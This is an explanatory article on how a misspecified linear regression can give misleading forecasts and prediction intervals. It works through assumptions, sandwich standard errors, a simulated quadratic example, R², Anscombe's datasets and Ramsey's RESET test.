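# Model misspecification in forecasting: how a linear model that looks correct can mislead

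## How a linear model makes a forecast and what it assumes

Model misspecification is a mismatch between a statistical model and the data-generating process, the actual and usually unknown mechanism that produces the observations. A misspecified model has the wrong mathematical form, or describes random variation incorrectly, in a way that no choice of parameter values can fix. Because a forecast depends on the model's assumptions, a mistake in them can distort the predicted value, the stated margin of uncertainty, or both, and the available data may show little sign of it.

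The linear model is well suited to studying misspecification. Analysts in many fields use it, software fits it quickly, and its forecasting formula is short enough that a reader can see which part depends on each assumption.

### The line and the scatter around it

*Process Modeling*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines modelling as splitting the variation in one quantity into a deterministic component, which is a mathematical function of other quantities, and a random component, which follows a probability distribution. Its example is a fixed amount of gas in a tank. The pressure rises in proportion to the temperature, but the gauge is imperfect, so the readings scatter around a straight line. The full model includes assumptions about the scatter as well as the line, though people often use "model" to mean only the line. A forecast can go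 wrong if either part is wrong.

With a single predictor, the linear model is

$$y = a + bx + \text{error}.$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $x$ the predictor. The intercept $a$ is the average outcome when $x$ is zero, and the slope $b$ is the change in the average outcome for each extra unit of $x$, so $a + bx$ is the average outcome at $x$. The error is the difference between an individual outcome and that average. In the textbook version, the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ at every $x$. The standard deviation measures spread, and about 95% of draws from a normal distribution fall within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

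Nobody knows $a$ and $b$, so the analyst estimates them from $n$ past pairs of $x$ and $y$, usually by least squares. For any candidate line, take the vertical gap between each data point and the line, square it, and add up the squares. The least-squares line is the one with the smallest total. It always passes through the point of averages $(\bar x, \bar y)$, and its slope is

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar x)\,y_i}{S_{xx}}, \qquad S_{xx} = \sum (x_i - \bar x)^2.$$

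$S_{xx}$ grows as the predictor values spread out. The estimated slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the points at the far left and far right of the plot get the largest weights.

Residuals are the observed distances between the data points and the fitted line. They resemble the errors, which are the unobserved distances from the true average, only if the fitted line is close to the truth. According to OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, part of an online forecasting textbook, the residuals from any least-squares line with an intercept have an average of exactly zero and no correlation with the predictor. Least squares guarantees both properties whether the data are curved or straight, so neither is evidence that the model is right.

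### Point forecasts and prediction intervals

The point forecast at a new predictor value $x_0$ is the single number given by the fitted equation, $\hat y_0 = \hat a + \hat b x_0$. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on simple linear regression, has an example that relates skin cancer mortality to latitude across 49 US states. The fitted line is 389.2 − 5.98 × latitude, which gives about 150 deaths per 10 million people at 40 degrees north.

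That 150 is the best estimate of both the average mortality of all places at 40 degrees north and the mortality of one such place, say Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, but it is much less certain for the single place. The 95% confidence interval, a range for the average, runs from 144.6 to 155.6. The 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain a single future observation, runs from 111.2 to 188.9, about seven times as wide. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, keeps the two terms apart because they involve different sorts of probability statement. The average is a fixed but unknown number, while a future value is still random when the forecaster makes the forecast.

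The textbook prediction interval is

$$\hat y_0 \;\pm\; t \cdot s \cdot \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}}.$$

The quantity $s$, the estimate of $\sigma$, is calculated by summing the squared residuals, dividing by $n - 2$, and taking the square root. The divisor is $n - 2$ because the fit has already estimated two numbers, an intercept and a slope. The multiplier $t$ converts $s$ into a range with the desired probability. For 95%, $t$ is about 2.01 when $n$ is 50 and approaches the normal distribution's 1.96 as $n$ grows. It is slightly larger than 1.96 because $s$ is itself an estimate.

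The 1 under the square root represents the error in the new observation, which would remain even if the analyst knew the true line exactly. The $1/n$ represents uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term represents uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope has no effect on the forecast at the average predictor value $\bar x$, where the last term is zero, but its effect grows with distance from $\bar x$. Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) shows that the noise variance and the variance of the estimated line add because the new error is independent of the data used to fit the line.

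Delete the 1 and what is left is the confidence interval for the average outcome:

$$\hat y_0 \;\pm\; t \cdot s \cdot \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}}.$$

The average latitude in the skin cancer data is 39.5 degrees north. Moving the forecast from 40 degrees north to 28 widens the confidence interval from 11 deaths to about 30, but the prediction interval only from about 78 to about 82. Uncertainty in the slope widens both intervals as the forecast moves away from the average latitude. In the prediction interval, this effect is small compared with the scatter of individual observations around the line, which the 1 in the formula represents.

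Because of the same 1, more data can improve the forecast only up to a point. Suppose $s = 2$ and the forecast is made at the average predictor value, where the tilt term is zero.

| Observations | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.57 | ±4.06 |
| 5,000 | ±0.055 | ±3.92 |

A hundred times as much data makes the confidence interval about ten times narrower but shrinks the prediction interval by only about 3%. More data reduces the estimation error but not the noise, so the prediction interval's half-width cannot fall below 1.96 × 2 = 3.92. Chatfield adds that the effect of estimating the parameters on an interval's reliability falls in proportion to $1/n$. This effect can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, but it is likely to be smaller than the effect of uncertainty about the model's structure, which the formula does not include.

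The 95% attached to an interval is its nominal coverage, the probability that the forecaster states for it. This probability refers to repeating a whole procedure with fresh data each time, which means collecting a dataset, fitting the line, computing the interval, and checking whether it contains one new outcome. The Carnegie Mellon University notes illustrate this with a simulation in which the true line is known, using 1,000 repetitions with 42 observations in each dataset. If every assumption holds, the share of intervals that contain the new outcome approaches 95% over many repetitions. If a forecaster fits the line once and keeps using it, the long-run rate will be close to 95% but slightly above or below it. Fitting the line to a larger dataset would bring this rate closer to 95%, but observing more outcomes would not. Even a correct long-run rate is an average over the cases that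 arise, and if the model is wrong, the rate at a particular predictor value can be quite different.

### What each assumption supports

Penn State gives the conditions behind the formula as linearity, independent errors, normal errors and equal error variances. NIST's *What are the typical underlying assumptions in process modeling?* also requires that the data be a random sample from the process and that the analyst observe the predictor without error. A forecast also assumes that the future resembles the past, an assumption so obvious that textbooks do not always list it. Different parts of the forecast depend on different assumptions.

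The point forecast, which is the centre of both intervals, depends on the assumption of linearity. If the true average at $x_0$ lies 5 units above the fitted line, the confidence interval and the prediction interval both sit about 5 units too low, and their formulas don't allow for this error. The Carnegie Mellon University notes include an example, a regression of daily deaths in Chicago on temperature. With thousands of data points, the confidence limits around the line are narrow, but at high temperatures they exclude a flexible curve fitted to the same data, a sign that the line is systematically wrong there. The narrow limits show how precisely the data determine the position of a straight line, but not whether the relationship is straight.

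Using a single number $s$ for the spread of outcomes assumes that the spread is the same at every value of $x$. NIST's *The random errors have a constant standard deviation* notes that most methods use one estimate of the random variability for all their uncertainty calculations. If outcomes scatter by 1 at low values of $x$ and by 3 at high values, $s$ falls somewhere in between, so the prediction interval is too wide at low values and too narrow at high ones. The point forecast is affected less. Least squares gives the noisy region too much weight, so the line varies more from sample to sample than necessary, but the unequal spread does not bias it.

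The independence assumption is mostly a problem for data collected over time, where an outcome above the line today is often followed by another tomorrow. OTexts describes forecasts from such data as unbiased but inefficient, because the line ignores information in the recent residuals, and the prediction intervals are usually wider than they need to be. The confidence interval, by contrast, is typically too narrow. Its $1/n$ term counts every observation as a separate piece of information, but fifty observations that move together determine the line less precisely than fifty independent ones.

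The normality assumption supports the multiplier $t$, which is used to get from an error spread of about 2 to the claim that 95% of outcomes fall within about 4 of the forecast. The point forecast hardly depends on normality. Forecasting slides from the University of New Mexico list as requirements that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with one another and with the predictors, and separately describe normality as useful for prediction intervals.

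Every part of a linear model's forecast depends on the future resembling the past. According to the standards body ASTM, a prediction interval assumes that the future sample comes from the same process, under the same conditions, as the original one. OTexts gives an example in which the variables have no stable connection. A regression of air passenger numbers in Australia on rice production in Guinea accounts for about 96% of the variation, only because both series trend upwards. Such a model can give reasonable forecasts for a short while, but generally will not continue to do so.

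Chatfield also distinguishes residuals from true forecast errors, which are the errors on data not used to fit the model. If the model is correct and does not change, one-step-ahead forecast errors should be similar to the residuals. In practice, forecast errors typically have a larger variance, often much larger. Chatfield's explanations include a wrong choice of model and a change in the underlying process. When forecast errors vary more than the residuals, an interval whose width is calculated from the residuals will be too narrow.

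Extrapolation, predicting outside the range of predictor values used to fit the model, depends on both linearity and continuity with the past. When the predictor is the calendar date, every forecast of the future is an extrapolation. STAT 350's *Prediction and Robustness*, a chapter of university course notes, fits a line to data on 14 biodiesel fuels to predict cetane number, a measure of ignition quality, from iodine value. The equation gives a cetane number of 75.2 at an iodine value of zero, but the fuels' iodine values range only from 59 to 132. The tilt term widens the interval outside the data to allow for uncertainty about the line's slope, but not for the possibility that the line bends or stops.

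### Why the central limit theorem does not rescue the prediction interval

Normality is the assumption analysts dismiss most readily, and for some purposes they are right to. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent quantities is approximately normal even if the quantities themselves are not, provided that their variance is finite and no small group of them dominates the total. The estimated slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and STAT 350 derives the same property for the intercept and for the estimated average at any $x_0$. All three are therefore close to normal in a large sample, which is why Penn State can allow the errors to deviate substantially from normality when the aim is a confidence interval and the sample is large.

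A new observation at $x_0$ equals the average outcome there plus one new error, drawn from whatever distribution the errors have. The central limit theorem does not apply to this error because it is a single draw rather than an average. A larger sample makes the prediction interval depend more on the shape of the error distribution, because the estimation error, which the theorem makes normal, shrinks towards zero and leaves only the new error.

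The effect of non-normal errors on a prediction interval's coverage depends on the shape of their distribution. *How should we do linear regression?* (El Khamlichi, 2025) considers a linear model that is correct except for normality, with errors that do not depend on the predictors and have a finite standard deviation $\sigma$. As the sample grows, the coverage of the standard 95% prediction interval approaches the probability that a single error lies within 1.96$\sigma$ of zero. For normal errors, that probability is 95%. For errors spread evenly over a fixed range, it is 100%, because they never exceed about 1.73$\sigma$, so the interval is wider than necessary. In the worst case it is 74%, or 63% for a nominal 90% interval.

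Those minimum coverage rates come from the general bound $1 - 1/z^2$, with $z$ equal to 1.96 or 1.645. Coverage falls that low only under a contrived distribution, in which errors are exactly zero about three-quarters of the time (for the 95% interval) and otherwise lie at the interval's edge. Real errors usually reduce coverage less. But the shortfall comes from the error distribution, so collecting more observations does not reduce it.

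## What it means for a model to be misspecified

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. In the normal linear model with one predictor $x$, the parameters are $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$, and each setting gives a bell curve of outcomes $y$ at every $x$. The data-generating process produces a distribution $f(y \mid x)$, and the model's version is $g(y \mid x; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The model is correctly specified if some value of $\theta$ makes $g$ equal to $f$, and misspecified if none does.

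The normal linear model can be wrong about the average, spread or shape of the outcome's distribution, and which of these count as misspecification depends on the model's purpose. Someone who uses the line only to forecast averages makes no claim about the shape of the errors, so non-normal errors are not a misspecification for that purpose.

The definition is strict enough to include harmless errors. A normal distribution for adult heights is misspecified because it gives negative heights a positive probability, but that probability is too small to matter when forecasting heights.

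### Other reasons a forecast goes wrong

A correct model still has estimation error, the gap between the fitted parameters and the values that unlimited data would give. It also has noise, which more data cannot reduce, although another predictor may explain part of it.

Overfitting is easy to confuse with misspecification, but a correctly specified model can also overfit. A ninth-degree polynomial fitted to ten points scattered around a straight line passes through all ten and usually swings far from the line beyond them. The model is still correctly specified, because it reduces to a straight line when the higher coefficients are zero. It forecasts badly because it estimates ten coefficients from ten points. In a small sample, a straight line fitted to slightly curved data is misspecified but may well forecast better than a larger model that contains the true curve.

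Structural change is a separate problem because the model may have been right when the analyst fitted it. Suppose outcomes scatter around a correctly fitted line with a standard deviation of 2, and after the last observation the whole relationship shifts up by 5. The 95% prediction interval extends 3.92 either side of the old line, so it contains about 29% of the new outcomes, and nearly all the rest fall above it. No check on the earlier data could have revealed this, because those data followed the model. Raising the intercept to match the newest outcomes would help, but fitting a better-shaped curve to the old data would not.

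Whether a model is misspecified depends on the period under study. If the intercept shifts between two periods, a model with one fixed intercept is misspecified for both periods together, but only the earlier period had happened at the time of the forecast. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) model the number of charges that police filed against 10,000 people arrested between 2007 and 2015. They point out that the governing statutes, the procedures and the mix of offenders were effectively unchanged over those years. A new criminal statute could make their model forecast badly, but this would not show that the model described 2007 to 2015 incorrectly.

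### A model can omit a cause and still be correct

Suppose a field's yield depends on its fertiliser and its soil quality, each measured from its average, and that farmers put more fertiliser on poor soil:

$$\text{yield} = 2 \times \text{fertiliser} + 3 \times \text{soil} + e, \qquad \text{soil} = -\text{fertiliser} + u.$$

Let fertiliser, $e$ and $u$ be independent and normal, with $e$ and $u$ each having a standard deviation of 1. All the variables are then jointly normal. A forecaster who has no soil data regresses yield on fertiliser alone. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

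$$\text{yield} = -\text{fertiliser} + (3u + e).$$

This is a correctly specified normal linear model. The average is a straight line, and the new error $3u + e$ is normal, independent of fertiliser, and has a constant standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Leaving out soil makes the forecast less precise, since the error has a standard deviation of 1 for a forecaster who knows the soil, but both forecasters' 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time.

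The slope of −1 is suitable for forecasting a field's yield from its fertiliser use, but not for deciding how much fertiliser to add. Fields with one more unit of fertiliser yield one unit less on average because they tend to have worse soil. Adding a unit of fertiliser to a given field raises its yield by two units. More generally, Berk and colleagues point out that a coefficient depends on which other predictors the regression includes, and can even change sign.

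The one-predictor model is correctly specified here because the variables are jointly normal. If soil came in only two grades, average yield would generally follow a curve as fertiliser increased, and the model would be misspecified. The forecast also depends on farmers continuing to take soil into account when they apply fertiliser. If they stopped, the slope for forecasting would change from −1 to 2, a structural change that a forecaster who knew about soil could have anticipated.

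### What fitting converges to

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the model is correct, the estimates converge to the true parameter values as the amount of data grows. A misspecified model has no true parameter values, but its estimates usually still converge. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) is the standard reference on what they converge to. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph, summarises the answer as the best approximation to the truth rather than the truth itself.

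"Best" here means smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(\theta) = E\big[\log f(Y \mid X)\big] - E\big[\log g(Y \mid X; \theta)\big].$$

Here $E$ denotes an average over the true distribution. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If it is 0.1 per observation, the true distribution typically gives a set of 100 observations a probability density about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as high as the model does.

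Only the last term involves $\theta$, so minimising $D$ means maximising the average of $\log g$. Maximum likelihood maximises the sample average of $\log g$, which approaches the true average as the sample grows. So if a single value of $\theta$ minimises $D$, the estimates approach that value under some technical conditions. Bayesian updating within a misspecified family concentrates probability on the same closest member.

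For the normal linear model the quantity to minimise is, apart from a constant,

$$\log \sigma + \frac{E\big[(Y - a - bX)^2\big]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For any $\sigma$, the best $a$ and $b$ minimize the average squared gap between the outcome and the line. He, Hu and colleagues, in *Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions*, note the same equivalence for normal distributions with known variance. The line with these coefficients is the best linear approximation, which least squares would find with unlimited data. Its slope $b^*$ is the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X$, and its intercept $a^*$ makes it pass through the point where both variables equal their means. The best $\sigma^2$ is then the average squared gap between the outcome and this line.

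A different measure of closeness can lead to a different choice of model from the family. According to Ghanem and Kuffner (2019), in *Discussion*, a forecaster whose model is correct should fit it by maximum likelihood, whatever scoring rule is used to evaluate the forecasts. That advice does not apply when the model is wrong. For yes-or-no outcomes, scoring rules that would all recover a correct model lead to different approximations when the model is misspecified. So a forecaster who distrusts the model has a reason to fit it with the same measure of error that will be used to evaluate it.

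### Nonlinearity and noise

Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations I*, split each outcome into three parts, without assuming that the relationship is straight. Let $\mu(x)$ be the true average outcome at $x$. Then

$$Y = \underbrace{a^* + b^*X}_{\text{best line}} + \underbrace{\mu(X) - a^* - b^*X}_{\text{nonlinearity } \eta(X)} + \underbrace{Y - \mu(X)}_{\text{noise } \varepsilon}.$$

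The nonlinearity and the noise add up to the population residual, $\delta = \eta(X) + \varepsilon$, which is the outcome's distance from the best line.

The nonlinearity averages zero over the whole population and has no correlation with $X$. If it had any linear trend left, tilting the line would reduce the squared gaps, and the line would not be the best one. The noise averages zero at every value of $X$, a stronger condition that makes it uncorrelated with every function of $X$, including the nonlinearity. These properties follow from how the terms are defined and require no assumptions about the data.

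Because the two parts are uncorrelated, their variances add:

$$E[\delta^2] = E[\eta(X)^2] + E[\varepsilon^2].$$

The residual variance $s^2$ from an ordinary regression converges to the sum of the noise variance and the average squared nonlinearity. If the noise variance is 4 and the squared nonlinearity averages 1, then $s$ approaches $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. An analyst who reads $s$ as pure noise cannot tell from $s$ alone that a fifth of the variance comes from the wrong shape. In a forecast at a fixed $x_0$, the noise changes sign from one outcome to the next, but the nonlinearity $\eta(x_0)$ is the same every time. Berk and colleagues call it a bias that does not disappear as the sample grows.

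The best line also depends on where the predictor values fall. Berk and colleagues imagine a study of pay and education in which men and women share one curved relationship but differ in their typical education. Straight lines fitted to each group have different slopes, which an analyst could mistake for a difference in how education affects pay. For the same reason, a line may pass every check over a narrow range of $x$ and be badly wrong over a wide one. A forecaster may therefore need a new line for a new range of predictor values, even though the data-generating process has not changed.

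### Whether to live with a wrong model

The usual response to these difficulties is the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong, but some are useful. Berk and colleagues complain that analysts often use it to dismiss the problem and then carry on as though the model were right. Mayo (2019), in *Excerpt from Excursion 4 Tour IV*, assumes that models are strictly false and thinks much of the point of using them is to learn where they fail.

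People disagree about what to do when they find a fault in a model. In *Models as Approximations*, a reply to critics, Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2019) list reasons to keep a model with a known fault. The fault may not matter for the model's purpose, a client may need a simple model or one comparable with earlier work, or the analyst may have registered the analysis plan before seeing the data. On this view, the analyst should openly treat the fitted line as an approximation and use measures of uncertainty that do not assume the model is correct.

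The traditional alternative is to repair the model until it passes its tests. Davison, Koch and Koh (2019), in *Comment*, defend a version of this approach and suggest that existing tests may detect misspecification better than the one Buja and colleagues propose. As quoted in the reply, they say an analyst should fix any easily detected divergence, so that those remaining are "on the borderline of detectability". This is appealing for forecasting because an analyst who sees a curve in the residuals but still forecasts from a straight line is throwing away information.

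Buja and colleagues call this principle "a recipe for reproducibility disasters". An analyst can respond to a curved residual plot by transforming the outcome, transforming a predictor or adding a term, and might have chosen differently with another sample from the same population. The standard formulas assume the analyst fixed the final model in advance. If the analyst instead tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the smallest residuals, that version probably fits best partly by chance, so $s$ will tend to be too small and the intervals too narrow. Passing the tests is also weak evidence for a model with many predictors. Buja and colleagues cite a result by Enno Mammen that, roughly, the residuals of such models tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like.

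The objection is strongest against confidence intervals and significance tests computed on the same data used to choose the model. A forecaster with enough data can repair the model on one part and measure its errors on the rest, where a lucky fit to the first part gives it no advantage. With forty observations, there may be too little data to set aside, which makes the objection harder to answer.

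### Sandwich standard errors

The standard error of a slope is the estimated standard deviation of the slope across repeated samples. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights $(x_i - \bar x)/S_{xx}$. If the outcomes vary independently, the variance of the slope is the sum of their individual variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. The usual formula puts the same $s^2$ in for every variance and arrives at $s^2/S_{xx}$. The sandwich formula puts in each observation's own squared residual $r_i^2$:

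$$\text{SE}_{\text{sandwich}}^2 = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar x)^2\, r_i^2}{S_{xx}^2}.$$

A single squared residual is a poor estimate of a variance, but the sum averages out the mistakes when the sample is large. The name comes from the version for several predictors,

$$(X'X)^{-1}\,(X'DX)\,(X'X)^{-1},$$

in which $X$ is the table of predictor values with a column of ones, $X'$ is its transpose, and $D$ holds the squared residuals on its diagonal. The same "bread" appears on both sides of the "meat".

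Most users know the sandwich formula as a remedy for unequal spread in the errors. Buja and colleagues stress White's less familiar result that it also works when the true relationship is curved, provided the observations are independent draws from one population. Even without noise, two samples from a curve fall on different parts of it and give different fitted lines, and the formula includes that variation.

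The correction to the standard error can be large in either direction. Buja and colleagues regress the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six tract characteristics. For the percentage of industrial use, the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.59, so an effect that looks clear at 2.8 standard errors from zero becomes doubtful at 1.5. For median income, the standard error falls from 0.19 to 0.11. A misspecified model does not always need the correction, though. In two examples that Davison and colleagues constructed, one with a curve and one with unequal spread, the usual standard error was off by only 2% and 4.5%.

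The sandwich formula for standard errors is less precise than the usual one when the model is correct. It is also much more sensitive to heavy tails, because an extreme residual at an extreme predictor value can dominate the sum in the formula. King and Roberts (2014) argue that sandwich standard errors, often called robust standard errors, expose problems in a model but do not fix them.

Freedman (2009), in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, objects to using the sandwich estimator to deal with misspecification. If the model is nearly right, the usual standard errors are nearly right too, and the sandwich estimator adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich estimator may give the correct variance for an estimate that has no meaning, except perhaps as a description. Freedman doubts that applied researchers should care about "the variance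 of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

This dilemma leaves out a common case, in which the average is a straight line and only the spread is unequal. The slope is then the quantity the analyst wants, but its usual standard error can still be badly wrong. Freedman was mainly concerned with outcomes that are either 0 or 1, where this case cannot arise in the same way because the average of such an outcome determines its variance. For curved relationships, Buja and colleagues reply that the slope still has a meaning. The least-squares slope is the average of the slopes of the lines through every pair of data points, with more weight on pairs that are far apart in $x$. This average is a reasonable summary of the overall direction of a relationship, but a forecast at a particular $x_0$ depends on the height of the line, which is still wrong by $\eta(x_0)$.

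### Why the prediction interval stays as it was

The sandwich formula corrects the estimated uncertainty about where the line is, which is a small part of a prediction interval. In the earlier example, with 50 observations, $s = 2$ and a forecast at the average predictor value, if the sandwich formula makes the standard error of the line's height 50% larger, the 95% confidence interval widens from ±0.57 to ±0.85. The prediction interval widens only from ±4.06 to ±4.11, and that difference shrinks with more data.

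For the remaining scatter of individual outcomes, the interval still uses a single $s$ at every $x$ and a multiplier from the normal distribution. Gelman (2017), in *A debate about robust standard errors*, prefers to model unequal variances directly. That does affect the forecast, because the interval can then widen where outcomes scatter more. Berk and colleagues keep the usual form of interval but choose the multiplier from past data to give the right average coverage. Neither change moves the centre of the interval, which at $x_0$ is still off by $\eta(x_0)$ if the average follows a curve.

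## When the relationship is not a straight line

When the true average follows a curve, a straight-line forecast at $x_0$ is off by the nonlinearity $\eta(x_0)$. This error can be too small to notice where the data lie and very large a short distance beyond them. A simulated example shows both. Let

$$y = x^2 + \text{noise},$$

with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

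### The best line depends on where the data fall

Over this range the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ is 1/12, and so is the variance of $x$, so the best linear approximation has a slope of 1. It passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), which makes it $x - 1/6$. The gap between the curve and the line is

$$\eta(x) = x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The curve is 1/6 above the line at both ends of the range and 1/12 below it in the middle. The root-mean-square gap is about 0.075, a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

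If $x$ runs from 1 to 2 instead, the same calculation gives the line $3x - 13/6$. The slope has tripled, although the data-generating process is the same. A line through two points of the parabola, at $x_1$ and $x_2$, has slope $x_1 + x_2$, and the least-squares slope is a weighted average of such slopes, which is 1 on the lower range and 3 on the upper one. Two teams with unlimited data, one sampling each range, could therefore correctly calculate slopes of 1 and 3, both with tiny standard errors.

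### A forecast outside the data

Suppose an analyst fits a line to 50 points between 0 and 1 and uses it to forecast at $x = 2$. The line typically predicts about 1.83, with a 95% prediction interval of about ±0.78. The true average at $x = 2$ is 4, more than four noise standard deviations above the interval's upper end of 2.61, so the interval almost never contains the outcome. The tilt term widens the interval only from ±0.63 at the centre of the data to ±0.78 at $x = 2$.

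An obvious check is to add $x^2$ to the regression and test, at the 5% level, whether its coefficient is zero. With 50 points, this test rejects the straight line in only about 40% of samples. The average squared nonlinearity is 1/180, or 0.0056, while the noise variance is 0.09, so the test statistic is typically about 1.8, below the 2.0 needed to reject. Raising the rejection rate to 80% would take about 130 points. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations of yes-or-no outcomes. Most tests detect a pronounced missing squared term almost every time in large samples, but all of them do considerably worse when the missing term is slight.

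Experience with the line would not give much warning either, because between 0 and 1 its intervals contain close to 95% of outcomes overall.

More data would not fix the forecast. As the sample grows, the fitted line approaches $x - 1/6$, which gives 1.83 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 4. The error stays near $4 - 1.83 = 2.17$, and the interval narrows around the wrong value. The table compares typical 95% prediction intervals at $x = 2$ from the straight line and from a model that adds a squared term.

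| Observations | Straight line | Line plus squared term |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.83 ± 0.78 | 4.00 ± 2.59 |
| 5,000 | 1.83 ± 0.61 | 4.00 ± 0.64 |

More data makes the curve easier to detect. With 5,000 points, the test would almost certainly reject the line, and the analyst could then change the model. With 50 points, the correct model's interval is more than three times as wide as the line's, because so few points give only a rough estimate of how strongly the average curves. The line's interval is narrower because the linear model assumes there is no curve.

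### R² and Anscombe's four datasets

Analysts often judge a regression by $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the fitted model accounts for. In the $x^2$ example, $R^2$ is about 0.47 for the best line. Noise limits even the true curve to about 0.50, so 0.47 doesn't suggest a fault.

If the inputs lie between 1 and 2, the best line's $R^2$ rises to 0.89, even though the line misses the curve by exactly the same amounts as before and the noise has not changed. The outcomes vary more over the steeper part of the parabola, so the same residuals are a smaller share of the total variance.

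Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 10* gives the large-sample value for a correct straight-line model:

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \sigma^2}.$$

A badly wrong model can have an $R^2$ near 1. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* demonstrates this with a straight line fitted to 50 simulated points that follow a parabola. The line has an $R^2$ of about 0.85. A correct model can also have an $R^2$ near zero if the predictor hardly varies or the noise is large.

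In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four datasets of eleven points each to show why analysts should plot their data. All four have the same fitted line, $y = 3 + 0.5x$, and nearly the same averages, variances and $R^2$ (0.67). One is an ordinary scatter around a straight line. Another is a smooth curve with almost no noise. A third is a nearly perfect straight line except for one outlier, which tilts the fit. In the last, ten points share the same $x$, so the eleventh determines the slope by itself.

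The prediction interval formula uses only quantities that the four datasets share, so at $x = 20$, beyond the data, it gives about 13.0 ± 4.1 for all of them. In the curved dataset, a parabola fits the points almost exactly and predicts about −1 there.

### Residual plots and Ramsey's RESET test

A plot of the residuals against the fitted values would clearly show Anscombe's curve. If the model is right, the points form a shapeless band around zero. A U or an S suggests a missing curved term, and a fan suggests unequal spread. Noise makes such plots harder to read. In the $x^2$ example, the residuals average about +0.17 at the ends and −0.08 in the middle, but individual residuals scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. Fifty points may show a faint U or none, and people also see patterns in pure noise.

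The statistician James Ramsey proposed a formal test for the wrong functional form in 1969, the Regression Equation Specification Error Test, or RESET. It works as follows:

1. Fit the model and calculate the fitted value $\hat y$ for every observation.
2. Fit a larger model that includes the original predictors and powers of the fitted values, usually $\hat y^2$, $\hat y^3$ and $\hat y^4$.
3. Compare the two fits by calculating

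$$F = \frac{(R^2_{\text{new}} - R^2_{\text{old}})/m}{(1 - R^2_{\text{new}})/(n - k - m - 1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of added powers and $k$ the number of original predictors.

4. Reject the original model if $F$ is larger than a correct model would produce 5% of the time. The cutoff comes from the F distribution with $m$ and $n - k - m - 1$ degrees of freedom.

If a model has many predictors, powers of $\hat y$ replace the dozens of terms needed to include all their squares and products. With a single predictor, adding $\hat y^2$ is equivalent to adding $x^2$. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) uses RESET this way to decide whether a relationship needs a squared term.

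If adding $\hat y^2$ to the regression for a 50-point sample from the $x^2$ example raises $R^2$ from 0.47 to 0.50, $F$ is about 2.8. This is below the cutoff of 4.05, so the test does not reject the straight line. Adding $\hat y^3$ and $\hat y^4$ as well lowers the chance of detecting this curve from about 40% to about 26%, because the extra terms increase the improvement in fit needed to reject the line but explain nothing more.

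RESET can miss a more complicated curve if it uses too few powers. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) simulated a curve with many turning points, and RESET with powers up to four often failed to detect it. They recommend including powers up to six, which did no harm with simpler curves in their simulations. The best choice depends on the shape of the curve, which the analyst doesn't know.

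Li and colleagues also compared RESET with human readers of residual plots. They showed 443 people sets of 20 plots, one from a misspecified model and 19 simulated from a correct one, and asked them to pick out the plots that looked most different. This guards against seeing patterns in noise, because a real fault has to stand out from 19 plots that vary only by chance. Among the sets where the model omitted a curve and the predictor was evenly spread, RESET rejected the model in 69% and the viewers in 32%. RESET also rejected every model that the viewers did.

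They conclude that conventional tests are too sensitive because they reject models for faults too small to matter. That is reasonable for forecasts inside the range of the data, but much less convincing for extrapolation, where a fault that looks small in the data can cause large forecast errors. In the $x^2$ example, even the more sensitive method usually fails to detect the curve, and the forecast at $x = 2$ is wrong by 2.17.

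A rejection also does not show which fault the model has. In one of Li and colleagues' illustrations, the model lacked a cubic term, but tests for unequal spread and non-normal errors rejected it too. A pass is even weaker evidence. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cautions that passing RESET means only that the test found none of the faults it can detect, not that the specification is correct.

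### No check on the sample can test the curve beyond it

Three data-generating processes can all follow $x^2$ between 0 and 1 but differ beyond 1. The first continues along the parabola and reaches 4 at $x = 2$. The second continues in a straight line with the parabola's slope at $x = 1$ and reaches 3 at $x = 2$. The third stays flat at 1. Data from between 0 and 1 have the same distribution under all three, so nothing an analyst calculates from those data can help distinguish the processes. This includes $R^2$, a residual plot, a RESET statistic and the error on randomly held-out points.

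This also applies to the correct model. With 5,000 points, the model with a squared term predicts 4.00 ± 0.64 at $x = 2$, an interval that excludes both 3 and 1. The prediction is accurate if the parabola continues, but the analyst cannot tell from the data whether it does. The analyst needs observations at larger values of $x$, or an outside reason to expect a particular shape, such as a physical law or a known ceiling.

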